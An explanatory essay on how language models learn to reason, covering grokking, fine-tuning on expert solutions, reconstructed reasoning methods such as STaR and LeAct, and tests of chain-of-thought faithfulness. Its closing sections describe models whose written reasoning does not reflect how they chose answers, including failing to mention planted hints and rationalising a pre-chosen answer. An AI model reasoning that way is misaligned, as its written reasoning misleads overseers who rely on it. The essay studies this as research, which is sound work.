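A network that has only memorised its training answers sometimes learns a general rule if training continues long enough. Researchers call this grokking. The network's accuracy on the training examples reaches its maximum early, while its accuracy on new examples stays low until much later.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of reasoning about stored facts. Composition chains facts. For example, if Ana's mother is Beth and Beth was born in Lima, then Ana's mother was born in Lima. Comparison uses two facts of the same kind, such as two people's ages, to decide who is older. Transformers learned to do both without written steps, but only through grokking. Only comparison still worked on examples from outside the range of the training data.

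Wang and colleagues link the change to efficiency. Memorising every combination of facts takes more of a network's capacity than storing each fact once and learning a general way to combine them, and prolonged training can favour the solution that uses less. Whether this happens depends on the data. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites findings that a network needs many examples that combine facts, and struggles when the two facts come from different paragraphs of its training text.

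Long training does not guarantee that a network learns a general procedure. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that grokking and forming such a procedure can each occur without the other. Its networks followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, and the extra training mainly fitted memorised facts into that path.

Grokking also doesn't contradict the multiplication result. It begins after a network has learned its training answers. The answer-only network of Bai and colleagues never learned them, so sixty passes through the data did not test whether it could grok.

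### What separates a general procedure from a shortcut

In the successful cases, a network could usually improve a little at a time. With numbers of mixed lengths, learning 3 × 4 immediately improves some answers, and learning to carry improves more. With only four-digit numbers, a network has to combine ten products correctly before it can reliably produce the thousands digit. Parity is the extreme case, because knowing part of the procedure doesn't improve the answers.

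Giving intermediate results a predictable place also helped, whether through added zeros, spaces between digits or a fixed order of steps. Shuffling the steps removed that predictability, and the network learned a shortcut even though its training included easy one-step and two-step problems. Grokking also requires the general procedure to be more efficient for the network than memorising the answers.

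This explanation is still a hypothesis, because no single experiment varied all these conditions and the networks differed in size, data and length of training. It predicts that a network trained only on answers will learn more when the training set also contains the answers to the smaller problems inside each large one.

High accuracy on familiar problems doesn't show which kind of method a network has learned. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) describes a small transformer trained to multiply two-, three- and four-digit numbers. It got 100 percent of the two-digit problems right, 98.9 percent of the three-digit problems and 80.5 percent of the four-digit problems, but none of the five-digit problems.

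## Why can copying polished expert solutions make a model worse?

Fine-tuning a capable model on polished, correct expert solutions can make it worse at new problems, even though the solutions include steps and not just answers. The solutions may leave out the search that led to them, or small steps that the model needs, or their wording may be too unlike anything the model would write.

### What a finished proof does not record

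In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues argued that a textbook solution to a hard problem is not a record of how anyone found it. In their account, an ordinary chain of thought puts steps s between the question q and the answer a:

p(a | q) = Σ p(a | s, q) × p(s | q),

where the sum runs over all the chains of steps that could lead to the answer. This works when someone can find the steps in the order they appear on the page. For hard problems, Xiang and colleagues add the thoughts z that came before the write-up:

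p(s, a | q) = Σ p(s, a | z, q) × p(z | q).

This sum runs over possible searches. Suppose one solver in ten tries an approach that works, nine in ten of those write the solution, and everyone else fails. The probability of the written solution is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09. Each thought in the search may be easy to predict from the one before. But the training text contains only q, s and a, so the model has to learn to get from the question to the solution without the thoughts in between. Xiang and colleagues call these missing thoughts the Meta Chain-of-Thought.

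The windmill problem shows how much a solution can leave out. In an example with five points, no three of them in a straight line, a line starts through one point with two others on each side. The line turns around that point until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. The old pivot ends up on the side the new one came from, so there are always two points on each side.

Any other point P also has a line through it with two points on each side, and at some moment the windmill must be parallel to that line. Two different parallel lines can't both split five points this way, so the windmill must be that line and pass through P. Since the windmill never stops turning, it returns to every point infinitely often.

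The proof is easy to follow, but nothing in the question suggests starting with equal halves. Xiang and colleagues point out that the solution is widely available online, but there is hardly any discussion of how the more obvious approaches fail. The version they print also skips the small step of explaining why the two sides stay equal when the pivot changes.

The evidence came from 2024 models. GPT-4o and Claude solved most of the easier problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, but struggled with the hardest. Most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones, but OpenAI's o1 did so only on the easiest problems. It wrote far more on hard problems, where its lead over the other models was also widest.

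Models have since far exceeded those limits and now help prove new theorems. Their success is compatible with Xiang and colleagues' argument, because reinforcement learning let them practise the search that textbooks leave out.

### Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 expert solutions

Mendes and colleagues directly tested what happens when a model copies expert solutions. They collected 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high school competition, with solutions from an online community of problem solvers. They kept only problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, had failed in all 32 attempts. A second set contained 669 olympiad proofs written by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Sets like these are small because expert solutions to very hard problems can cost more than $1,000 each.

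Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four attempts and one right answer, there are six possible pairs of attempts. Three of them miss the right answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. Mendes and colleagues made 128 attempts at each problem, so pass@128 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

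Fine-tuning on the 417 AIME solutions lowered the model's scores on new competition problems. Its scores on the training problems rose to among the highest of any method in the study, so the model had learned something from the solutions, but it did not carry over to new problems.

Copying human solutions can also damage skills the solutions don't cover. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,000 human-written algebra solutions. Its algebra score rose slightly, from 18.5 to 20.6 percent, but its score on school arithmetic fell from 41.3 to 26.4 percent. Training on solutions written by GPT-4 instead raised the algebra score to 30.2 percent and the arithmetic score to 55.3 percent. Llama 2's arithmetic score held steady after training on the human algebra solutions, but fell from 35 to 13 percent after training on human explanations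 of common-sense questions.

### Two kinds of shortcut

One of the two faults Mendes and colleagues identify is the didactic shortcut, in which an expert omits steps that a human reader can fill in. A model that copies the solution learns to skip those steps too, although it may need them to reach the right answer.

Having a model rewrite an expert's solution in more detail introduces a different problem, because the model can see the expert's results and may force its derivation to reach them. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalisation shortcut. In one of their examples, the model derived a result with an irrational part and ignored that part to get the known answer.

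Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), tries to deal with both. It uses two copies of the same model, a "student" given only the problem and a "teacher" also given the expert solution. For Qwen2.5, it was enough to prompt the teacher to write out a detailed solution as if solving the problem for the first time. Its solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

This worked less well for Qwen3, which already writes long chains of thought. The teacher kept referring to the solution it had been told not to mention, and it corrected itself less often than usual. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the two copies write together, in what they call a mixed policy rollout. The student proposes each token, which is kept if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 0.8 and otherwise replaced with one from the teacher. The text stays close to what the student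 would have written, while the teacher steers it towards the expert's solution. To save computation, they stopped each Qwen3 rollout after 256 tokens, so these models trained only on the opening of each solution.

The second part of the method is a contrastive loss, which pulls the student towards good reasoning and pushes it away from shortcuts. For the shortcuts, a third copy of the model gets only a list of the expert's intermediate results, plus the final answer if there is one. The student then minimises

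loss = Σ [D(student, teacher) − γ × D(student, shortcut copy)],

summed over the tokens of the rewritten solution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ. The weight γ was 0.1, so the pull towards the teacher was much stronger than the push away from the shortcut copy.

Suppose a solution uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the longest side of a right triangle whose short sides are 8 and 15. The shortcut copy gets only the numbers 64, 225, 289 and 17, and may jump straight from 64 to 289. The teacher has the full solution and is more likely to write 64 + 225 = 289, so the loss makes the jump less probable.

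### What the expanded solutions improved

Mendes and colleagues report gains of up to 31 percent in pass@128 across their models. For Qwen2.5, they compared DAIL with reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems, with and without hints, and on more than 40,000 other problems. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then within 128 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench |
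|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 / 51.7 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 6.8 / 33.5 |
| Outcome reward | 9.0 / 53.3 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 7.7 / 32.8 |
| Outcome reward, then hints | 11.0 / 46.7 | 3.3 / 36.0 | 8.0 / 30.8 |
| Outcome reward, 40,000 problems | 12.0 / 41.7 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 7.7 / 27.8 |
| DAIL | 8.8 / 63.3 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 6.4 / 37.8 |

With 128 attempts, DAIL did best on all three tests. It solved 38 of the 60 AIME problems, compared with 31 for the untrained model. With a single attempt, it did slightly worse than the untrained model on two of the three tests, so a user who asks once would notice no improvement.

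Pass@128 can also reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12 percent of the time. The gain on BeyondAIME, where answers have no such limit, is harder to explain by guessing, but it is only five problems out of 100.

The NuRL method did not help much. It gives the model a high-level hint based on the correct solution when all the model's own attempts fail. With one attempt per problem, the trained model did better than the untrained model on two of the three tests, but with 128 attempts it did worse on all three. Mendes and colleagues suspect that the model came to rely on the hints because the problems were so hard that it often needed them.

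Training the model on rationales it wrote itself, given only the final answers, also lowered its scores. These rationales were in the model's own style, so on problems this hard, a familiar style was not enough without the expert's method.

The contrastive loss helped less than the rewriting did. On BeyondAIME, a student that only imitated the teacher's probabilities solved 44 percent of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 46 percent for the full method and 41 percent for the untrained model. Imitating the shortcut copy lowered the figure to 38 percent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions produced high scores on the training problems but low scores on the tests, much as copying the originals did.

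Scores on graduate-level science questions barely changed. Qwen2.5's score with one attempt went from 34.1 to 35.1 percent, and Qwen3's changed by less than one point at every length limit. Qwen3's pass@128 rose by one to three points, but the questions are multiple choice, so a model with 128 attempts can get many of them right by chance. The overall score on a test of health advice did not change.

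The method's effect also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, solved 24 percent of the BeyondAIME problems in 128 attempts both before and after training. A Llama model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output improved from 45 to 57 percent. A model apparently needs some skill of its own before it can make use of an expert's solution.

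### Wrong solutions that train better than right ones

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that training on solutions with wrong answers could work better than training on correct human ones. This is unexpected if expert solutions fail because of what they leave out, since correct and complete reasoning should then make the best training data. The researchers had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, attempt each training problem up to 64 times, and sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the human solutions, the right attempts or the wrong ones.

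| Training data | Gemma 2B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, GSM8K | Gemma 2B, MATH | Gemma 9B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 29% | 39% | 17% | 30% |
| Machine solutions, right answer | 38% | 58% | 23% | 34% |
| Machine solutions, wrong answer | 40% | 59% | 19% | 32% |

These are the best scores each model reached at any point in training, so they are all optimistic. Training on the human solutions did not make these models worse. Gemma 2B started at 12 percent on MATH without examples in its prompt, and the human solutions improved its score, though less than the other solutions did. These models had only been pretrained, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned a way of working through problems that copying could disrupt.

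A wrong answer doesn't mean the whole solution is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's failed attempts and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten attempts with the right answer, four had fundamental flaws. In one, the model counted the ways to choose four school courses, counted some of them twice, and still got the correct total of nine.

To find out how much error a model can tolerate, the researchers also had Gemma write completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. Gemma 2B scored 18 percent on MATH when a quarter of the training solutions were flawed, about the same as with human solutions, and 8 percent when all of them were. Before training, the flawed solutions were as easy for the model to predict as the good ones, and much easier than the human ones, so the low score shows that training on predictable solutions isn't enough to teach a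 model to reason.

Correctness also mattered more in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on right attempts scored 34 to 38 percent, and those trained on wrong attempts scored 16 to 21 percent. A small slip ruins a Countdown solution, whereas a solution to a word problem may still show a sound method despite one arithmetic mistake. There were no human Countdown solutions to compare with.

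In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They collected 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems. Models trained on the wrong solutions were 97.7 percent as accurate as those trained on the right ones. They even improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had copied. Qwen3-4B's score on these problems rose 21.5 points to 34.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent after training on right solutions.

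Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn ways of working from such data, like breaking a problem down and keeping a long derivation going, and apply them to what they already know. This fits their results well, but the wrong solutions probably came more often from the harder problems, which could have hidden some of the harm done by the errors.

### Missing steps or unfamiliar style?

Rewriting a solution in DAIL both adds steps and changes its style, so the results can't show whether the missing steps or the style causes the harm. Other experiments change one and try to hold the other fixed.

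In *Mind the Gap* (2025), researchers deleted one, two or three intermediate steps at random from solutions in MetaMathQA, a large training set, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version. The model's best score on GSM8K fell from 70.5 percent with the complete solutions to 66.6, 61.8 and 48.4 percent, and to 17.7 percent with all the intermediate steps removed. The remaining lines were unchanged, so missing steps can do harm even when the style stays the same. Random deletion probably exaggerates this harm, since experts tend to leave out the easy steps.

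The researchers also trained a model to find and fill gaps in existing solutions. Filling the gaps in one large set of competition solutions raised Llama's average score across six tests from 43.9 to 49.7 percent. The added steps were in a machine's style, which might have helped regardless of their content. But when a similar model added steps at random places, the gains were usually smaller. For a small Qwen model, the gain was 0.6 points with random placement and 3.4 points when the steps filled real gaps.

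Chandra and colleagues tested style instead by having Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions without adding any detail. This raised Gemma 2B's score on MATH from 17 to 20 percent and Gemma 9B's from 30 to 37 percent, higher than with any other training data in the comparison. On programming problems, a small Qwen model's score rose from 28 to 46 percent.

They attribute the gains to lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. But rewording lowered the perplexity of the solutions only from 4.00 to 3.87. Either small differences in familiarity have a large effect, or the rewording improved something else, such as the order or clarity of the steps.

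Ren and colleagues come closest to comparing both explanations in one experiment. Mistral scored 43.4 percent after training on human solutions to school word problems. The score rose to 50.6 percent when GPT-4 added detail to those solutions step by step. It reached 59.7 percent when Mistral trained on GPT-4's own answers, although these were little more than half as long as the detailed solutions. On algebra, the extra detail added less than two points and GPT-4's own answers added almost ten. More steps helped, but something about GPT-4's own answers helped more. Their style may not have been the only reason, because GPT-4 could also choose a different method.

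Later studies of models that already reason well also suggest that the problem is style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that small models can get worse at mathematics after training on solutions that a stronger model has improved. It attributes this to the stronger model's unfamiliar presentation, not to a lack of useful corrections. *Weasel* (2026) reports that fine-tuning web agents on another source's reasoning sometimes made them worse. Its remedy was to keep the expert's actions but have the agent write its own reasons for them.

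None of these experiments restores the search that Xiang and colleagues thought was missing. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to restore it by hand. They asked experienced competition solvers to write out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail. They then revised the solutions three times, first adding failed approaches, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them.

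Fine-tuned on these solutions, Qwen2.5-32B solved between 3.9 and 5.5 percent of a set of hard competition problems in one attempt, and the revisions did not help. When it was fine-tuned instead on 50 solutions to the same problems written by QwQ, a reasoning model, it solved 19.3 percent. Training on QwQ's wrong solutions worked just as well, at 21.2 percent. Removing phrases such as "but wait" from QwQ's solutions made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from learning those phrases.

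Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them. When a language model edited the final version, the score rose from 4.5 percent to 7.8 or 10.0 percent, depending on the instructions, even though the edited solutions were shorter. That supports their explanation, but well over half the gap to QwQ remained. The solvers had also reconstructed their searches for a reader, whereas QwQ wrote its solutions while it was still looking for the answer.

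How easily people can follow a solution may be a poor guide to how well it trains a model. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning were the most accurate of those compared, but people rated that reasoning the hardest to interpret.

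## Can the missing reasoning be reconstructed from finished work?

The competition solvers in Du and colleagues' study tried to write down their searches afterwards, but their accounts made poor training data. A language model can attempt the same reconstruction by reading a finished piece of work and proposing thoughts that could have led to it. Researchers then keep the proposals that pass some test and train a model on them. This is inexpensive and works on almost any expert text, but a model that has seen the conclusion may invent a justification for it.

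### Starting from questions and answers

Later versions build on the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with answers, but only about ten examples of written reasoning. The method repeats the following steps:

1. The model attempts every question, writing its reasoning and then an answer, with the examples in its prompt as a guide.
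2. The researchers keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers keep this reasoning if it ends in the right answer, and delete the hint. The training data then looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and the new model starts again at step 1.

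The loop ends when scores stop rising. Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rationalisation. Without those steps, the method is close to training with an outcome reward, and the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, a problem the hints are meant to fix.

| Training | CommonsenseQA (everyday questions, five options) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
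| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The model therefore learned more from reasoning it wrote itself than from the bare answers. The hints made little difference on GSM8K, where they added reasoning for only 0.5 percent of the training questions. They helped more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1 percent to 32 percent after one round with hints.

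But a right answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In some of the failures that Zelikman and colleagues collected, the model wrote that an option was correct because it had a property the answer must have, without giving any reason why it had that property. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because guesses are sometimes right. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, guessing gets another 12 percent right, so almost a quarter of the reasoning that passes the filter is unsound (12 out of 52). With two options, the share is 43 percent (30 out of 70).

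Zelikman and colleagues also tried to collect more right answers by making the model's attempts more random. This produced more bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition problems, the written steps drifted into nonsense.

### Adding thoughts to ordinary text

Most expert writing doesn't come as questions with checkable answers, so *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* tries to explain each passage of a document instead. For each passage in a set of mathematical web pages, GPT-4o-mini wrote the missing background and steps that lead up to it. A model with 1.1 billion parameters then trained on this added reasoning and the passages together.

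After training on passages paired with their reconstructed thoughts, the model scored 25.4 percent on MATH. The same model scored 5.7 percent after training repeatedly on the original pages, and 11.2 percent when it had enough new pages to avoid repetition. Separating the thoughts from their passages and mixing them with unrelated text lowered the MATH score to 22.4 percent and the GSM8K score much more, from 33.6 to 20.2 percent. So the model benefited from seeing which thoughts went with which text, though much of the MATH gain came from the thoughts alone.

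GPT-4o-mini was far more capable than the model it was helping, so these gains could come partly from learning from a stronger model. In a second experiment, the small model started with a limited set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then wrote its own. It proposed four for each passage, and a scoring rule favoured the more useful ones. The small model improved over at least three rounds, which is better evidence that reconstruction itself helps.

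*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* tried something similar on 150,000 scientific and mathematical texts and 150,000 legal ones. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B wrote the missing thoughts, and the base version trained on them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 65.8 percent before this training, 67.3 percent after training on the original scientific texts, and 69.1 percent after training on the same texts with thoughts added. Adding thoughts to the legal texts also raised its scores in science and mathematics, from 66.2 to 68.3 percent. The model had apparently learned general habits of working through a problem, not just legal reasoning.

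The invented thoughts can be quite unlike an expert's. One legal text explains why a court will remove commercial information from its published decision. The thoughts written for it are plain rationalisation, opening with "I need to justify redacting information from the court decision" and continuing with a search for a good argument. Another example involves three number systems, where K contains E and E contains F. A one-line proof depends on E containing F, but the thoughts begin with the fact that K contains F, which doesn't prove the point, and the right reason appears only later. The researchers limited the length of the thoughts but did not check whether they were correct.

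Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, put the thoughts after the document instead. They asked a model to simulate an expert analysing the text, so the result is closer to a reader's notes than to the author's reasoning. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on documents with thoughts scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K and 21.8 percent on MATH. The model trained on documents alone scored 19.2 and 9.1 percent, although it had seen about three times as many documents.

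Because the thoughts come after the document, they can't help the model predict a difficult step when it first appears. They explain the same material a second time, more slowly. Wang and colleagues did not filter the thoughts by whether they helped, and the model that wrote them had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Their results therefore show that the added text is good training material, but not that it recovers what the document's author was thinking.

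### Rewarding thoughts that predict what comes next

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) added a test during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. First, a large model inserted thoughts into ordinary text, and a smaller model learned to imitate the result. The smaller model then read the beginning of a text, wrote its own thought and continued the text. Another copy of the large model compared this continuation with the real one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched well enough and 0 otherwise.

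The table gives Llama-3-8B's average score on five tests of mathematics and science, before and after further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Mid-training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| Original text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then the judge's reward | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Most of the final gain came from imitating the large model's thoughts, and the judge's reward added a few points. Imitation hurt Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics. Its score on 500 MATH problems fell from 74.9 to 57.3 percent, and the judge's reward brought it back to 74.6 percent. Tan and colleagues saw a gain on graduate-level science questions, however, from 38.8 percent at the start to 42.5 percent at the end.

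### Experts that never explain themselves

A poker solver calculates how often a player should fold, call or raise in each situation, but gives no reasons. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, call such programs silent experts and try to turn their moves into written reasoning. The student was Qwen3-8B, which had first trained on a starter set of reasoning from stronger language models. Each round then had four steps:

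1. The student sees a situation in the game and a rough description of the solver's strategy, such as "fold often; call sometimes; raise never". It writes eight explanations.
2. The researchers remove the description. For each explanation, the student predicts how often to take each action, using only the situation and the explanation.
3. They keep up to two explanations that bring the prediction closer to the solver's strategy than the student's own reasoning does.
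4. The student trains to write these explanations, followed by the solver's exact probabilities.

If x is the situation, z the explanation and y an action, the score for that action is

Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x),

and the researchers average it over the solver's actions. Suppose the solver folds 70 percent of the time and calls 30 percent, while the student's own reasoning leads it to fold 40 percent and call 60 percent. An explanation that changes the student's prediction to 60 and 40 percent scores 0.7 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.16, so it can stay. One that makes the student fold 95 percent of the time scores about −0.14, because it goes too far, and the researchers discard it.

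Yang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In the first, the student trained on the solver's strategy with no reasoning. In the second, the student wrote its reasoning without seeing the strategy, then trained on the attempts that came closest to the solver's strategy, much as in STaR without hints. The table gives each student's exploitability, which measures how much a perfect opponent could win from it, so lower is better.

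| Game | Situations | No reasoning | Strategy not shown | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified poker, small deck | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Simplified poker, large deck | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |

Memorising the solver's strategy worked best with a small deck, but LeAct was clearly better with a large one. In a separate test on card ranks missing from the training data, LeAct's error was about a third of the other students', though still much higher than on familiar cards. Choosing explanations at random from the same pool led to weaker play, so the filter picks out more useful ones.

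The results were less clear on a cube-stacking robotics task, where successful runs by large language models replaced the solver. In a single attempt, the LeAct student put 35 percent of the cubes in place on familiar tasks, down from 54 percent before the LeAct rounds. It improved only when the researchers took the best of 64 attempts, where it reached 89 percent, up from 82 percent.

### Many lines of thought, one conclusion

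The main objection to all these methods is that different lines of thought can lead to the same conclusion. If q is the question, a the answer and s a line of thought, Bayes' rule gives

p(s | q, a) ∝ p(s | q) × p(a | s, q),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is how well a line of thought accounts for the answer. When two account for it equally well, only the first factor can separate them, and that is how likely the model was to think that way in the first place.

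In the 12 × 34 example, suppose a model splits 34 into 30 and 4 nine times out of ten, and otherwise splits 12 into 10 and 2. Both methods give 408, so seeing the answer doesn't change those odds, whichever method the writer used. A detailed proof rules out more alternatives than a bare answer does, but wherever the finished work leaves a choice open, the reconstruction reflects the model's habits rather than the expert's.

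A filter can't remove this ambiguity. It can still remove some kinds of bad reasoning.

| Test for a proposed line of thought | What it removes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| It ends in the right answer | Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer | Lucky guesses and errors that cancel out |
| It ends in the right answer, which the model has already seen | Very little | Reasoning that assumes what it should show |
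| It brings the student's prediction closer to the expert's action | Explanations that don't help the student | Restatements of the action and false reasons that happen to help |
| It leads to a continuation that a judge accepts | Thoughts that lead the model astray | Mistaken or unused thoughts before a good continuation |

STaR's hints are the weakest case, since the model only has to repeat an answer it can see. This makes forced steps more likely, like those Mendes and colleagues found when a model rewrote expert solutions. Tan and colleagues' judge avoids this particular problem because the model writes its thought before seeing the real continuation.

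LeAct hides the solver's strategy during the test, but an explanation can repeat it. One example that passed the filter mentions a card that doesn't match the one on the table and an opponent's bet, which are real reasons to fold. Its last sentence advises the player to "lean toward folding, mix in calls, and rarely raise", which is almost the description the student had been given. The score covers the whole explanation, so it can't show whether the reasons or the last sentence improved the prediction. Scoring the explanation again without that sentence would help separate their effects.

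Yang and colleagues argue that an explanation that merely restates the action scores near or below zero. But in a variant that trained the student on its own action probabilities instead of the solver's, 93.6 percent of the explanations restated the solver's strategy, and the student played much worse than with the standard method. They also checked the standard method for copying and found that explanations quoting the solver's exact probabilities scored lower on average than the rest. This is some evidence against simple copying, but the check would not have caught a strategy restated in words.

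The scoring rule in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* does discourage copying. If z is a thought and x the text that follows it, the weight is

w = p(z) × p(x | z) / q(z | x),

where q(z | x) is the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing the text. With made-up figures, a useful principle might have a probability of 0.01 in advance, give the text a probability of 0.2, and have a 0.05 chance of being proposed, for a weight of 0.04. A thought that copies the text might make it much more probable, at 0.9, but have a probability of only 0.0001 in advance and 0.3 afterwards. Its weight is 0.0003, so the rule is about 130 times as likely to pick the principle. LeAct's full derivation includes a similar penalty, but Yang and colleagues left it out because it was difficult to compute. They argue that this rarely changes which explanations rank highest.

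### The expert's reasoning or reasoning that works

Whether these objections matter depends on what the reconstruction is for. A historian of mathematics, or a lawyer who wants to know why a court ruled as it did, needs the reasoning the expert actually used. A developer may need only reasoning that helps a student model reach good answers on new problems.

LeAct can't meet the historian's standard even in principle, because a solver reaches its strategy through a long numerical calculation, not by reasoning about bluffs and unpaired cards. The student invents reasoning that leads to similar moves, although Yang and colleagues describe this as recovering the expert's reasoning. By the developer's standard, this worked in most of the games. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, also judged inferred reasoning mainly by its usefulness, and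 found that students trained on it did better than students trained on the answers and summaries alone.

Neither standard shows whether the trained student's own reasoning is faithful. A student could learn from an invented explanation and then use that kind of reasoning to choose its answers. Another student might get the same score by choosing each answer first and then writing reasoning to fit it, which is more likely if its training data came from a model that had seen the answer.

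The evidence for these methods is almost entirely about accuracy, strength of play and how well a model predicts text, none of which measures faithfulness. In a small survey by Zelikman and colleagues, people preferred the STaR model's reasoning to explanations written by humans, but they were judging how well it justified the answer, not whether the model had used it. LeAct's filter comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it checks that an explanation changes the student's prediction. But it checks explanations that the researchers supply during training, not those the student later writes.

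## Does training on answers alone detach the written reasoning from the answer?

Researchers test whether a model uses the reasoning it writes by changing the reasoning or the question and checking whether the answer changes. Results differ with the kind of training on answers: a model that imitates bare answers may stop writing useful reasoning altogether, whereas a model trained with an outcome reward usually keeps writing reasoning but receives the reward whether or not its answer depends on it.

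### Tests of faithfulness

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted three tests from Lanham and colleagues. In the simplest, the researcher cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer at once. Suppose a model working on 12 × 34 has written only "12 × 4 = 48". If it already answers 408, it didn't need the steps it would have written next. In the second test, dots replace the later steps, which removes their content but still leaves the model room to compute. In the third, another model rewords the steps. If the model relies on the meaning of the steps rather than their wording, its answer should stay the same.

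A researcher can also insert a mistake into the written reasoning. If "12 × 30 = 360" becomes "12 × 30 = 36", a model that relies on this line should answer 84. If the model still answers 408, it may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Another approach is to plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 418. If the model changes its answer to 418, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, used this approach.

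Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting or corrupting the reasoning and seeing if the answer changes. A second test is to plant a hint in the question and, when the hint affects the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned truncation into a score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning after each token and record the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens,

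CIR = (1/T) × Σ D(pₖ, p_T).

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty in bits. For 0.1 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The two probabilities have an uncertainty of 0.47 bits each, so D is 0.53. The table works out CIR for three chains with only four tokens each.

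| Probability of the final answer after each token | D at each token | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53, 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model was as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, so the reasoning made no difference. In the middle row, the model needed the second token to reach its answer, but the chain scores low because the answer didn't change after that. If only the first tenth of a long chain affected the answer, CIR would be just about 0.05. A low score can therefore mean that the model settled on its answer either before the chain or early in it.

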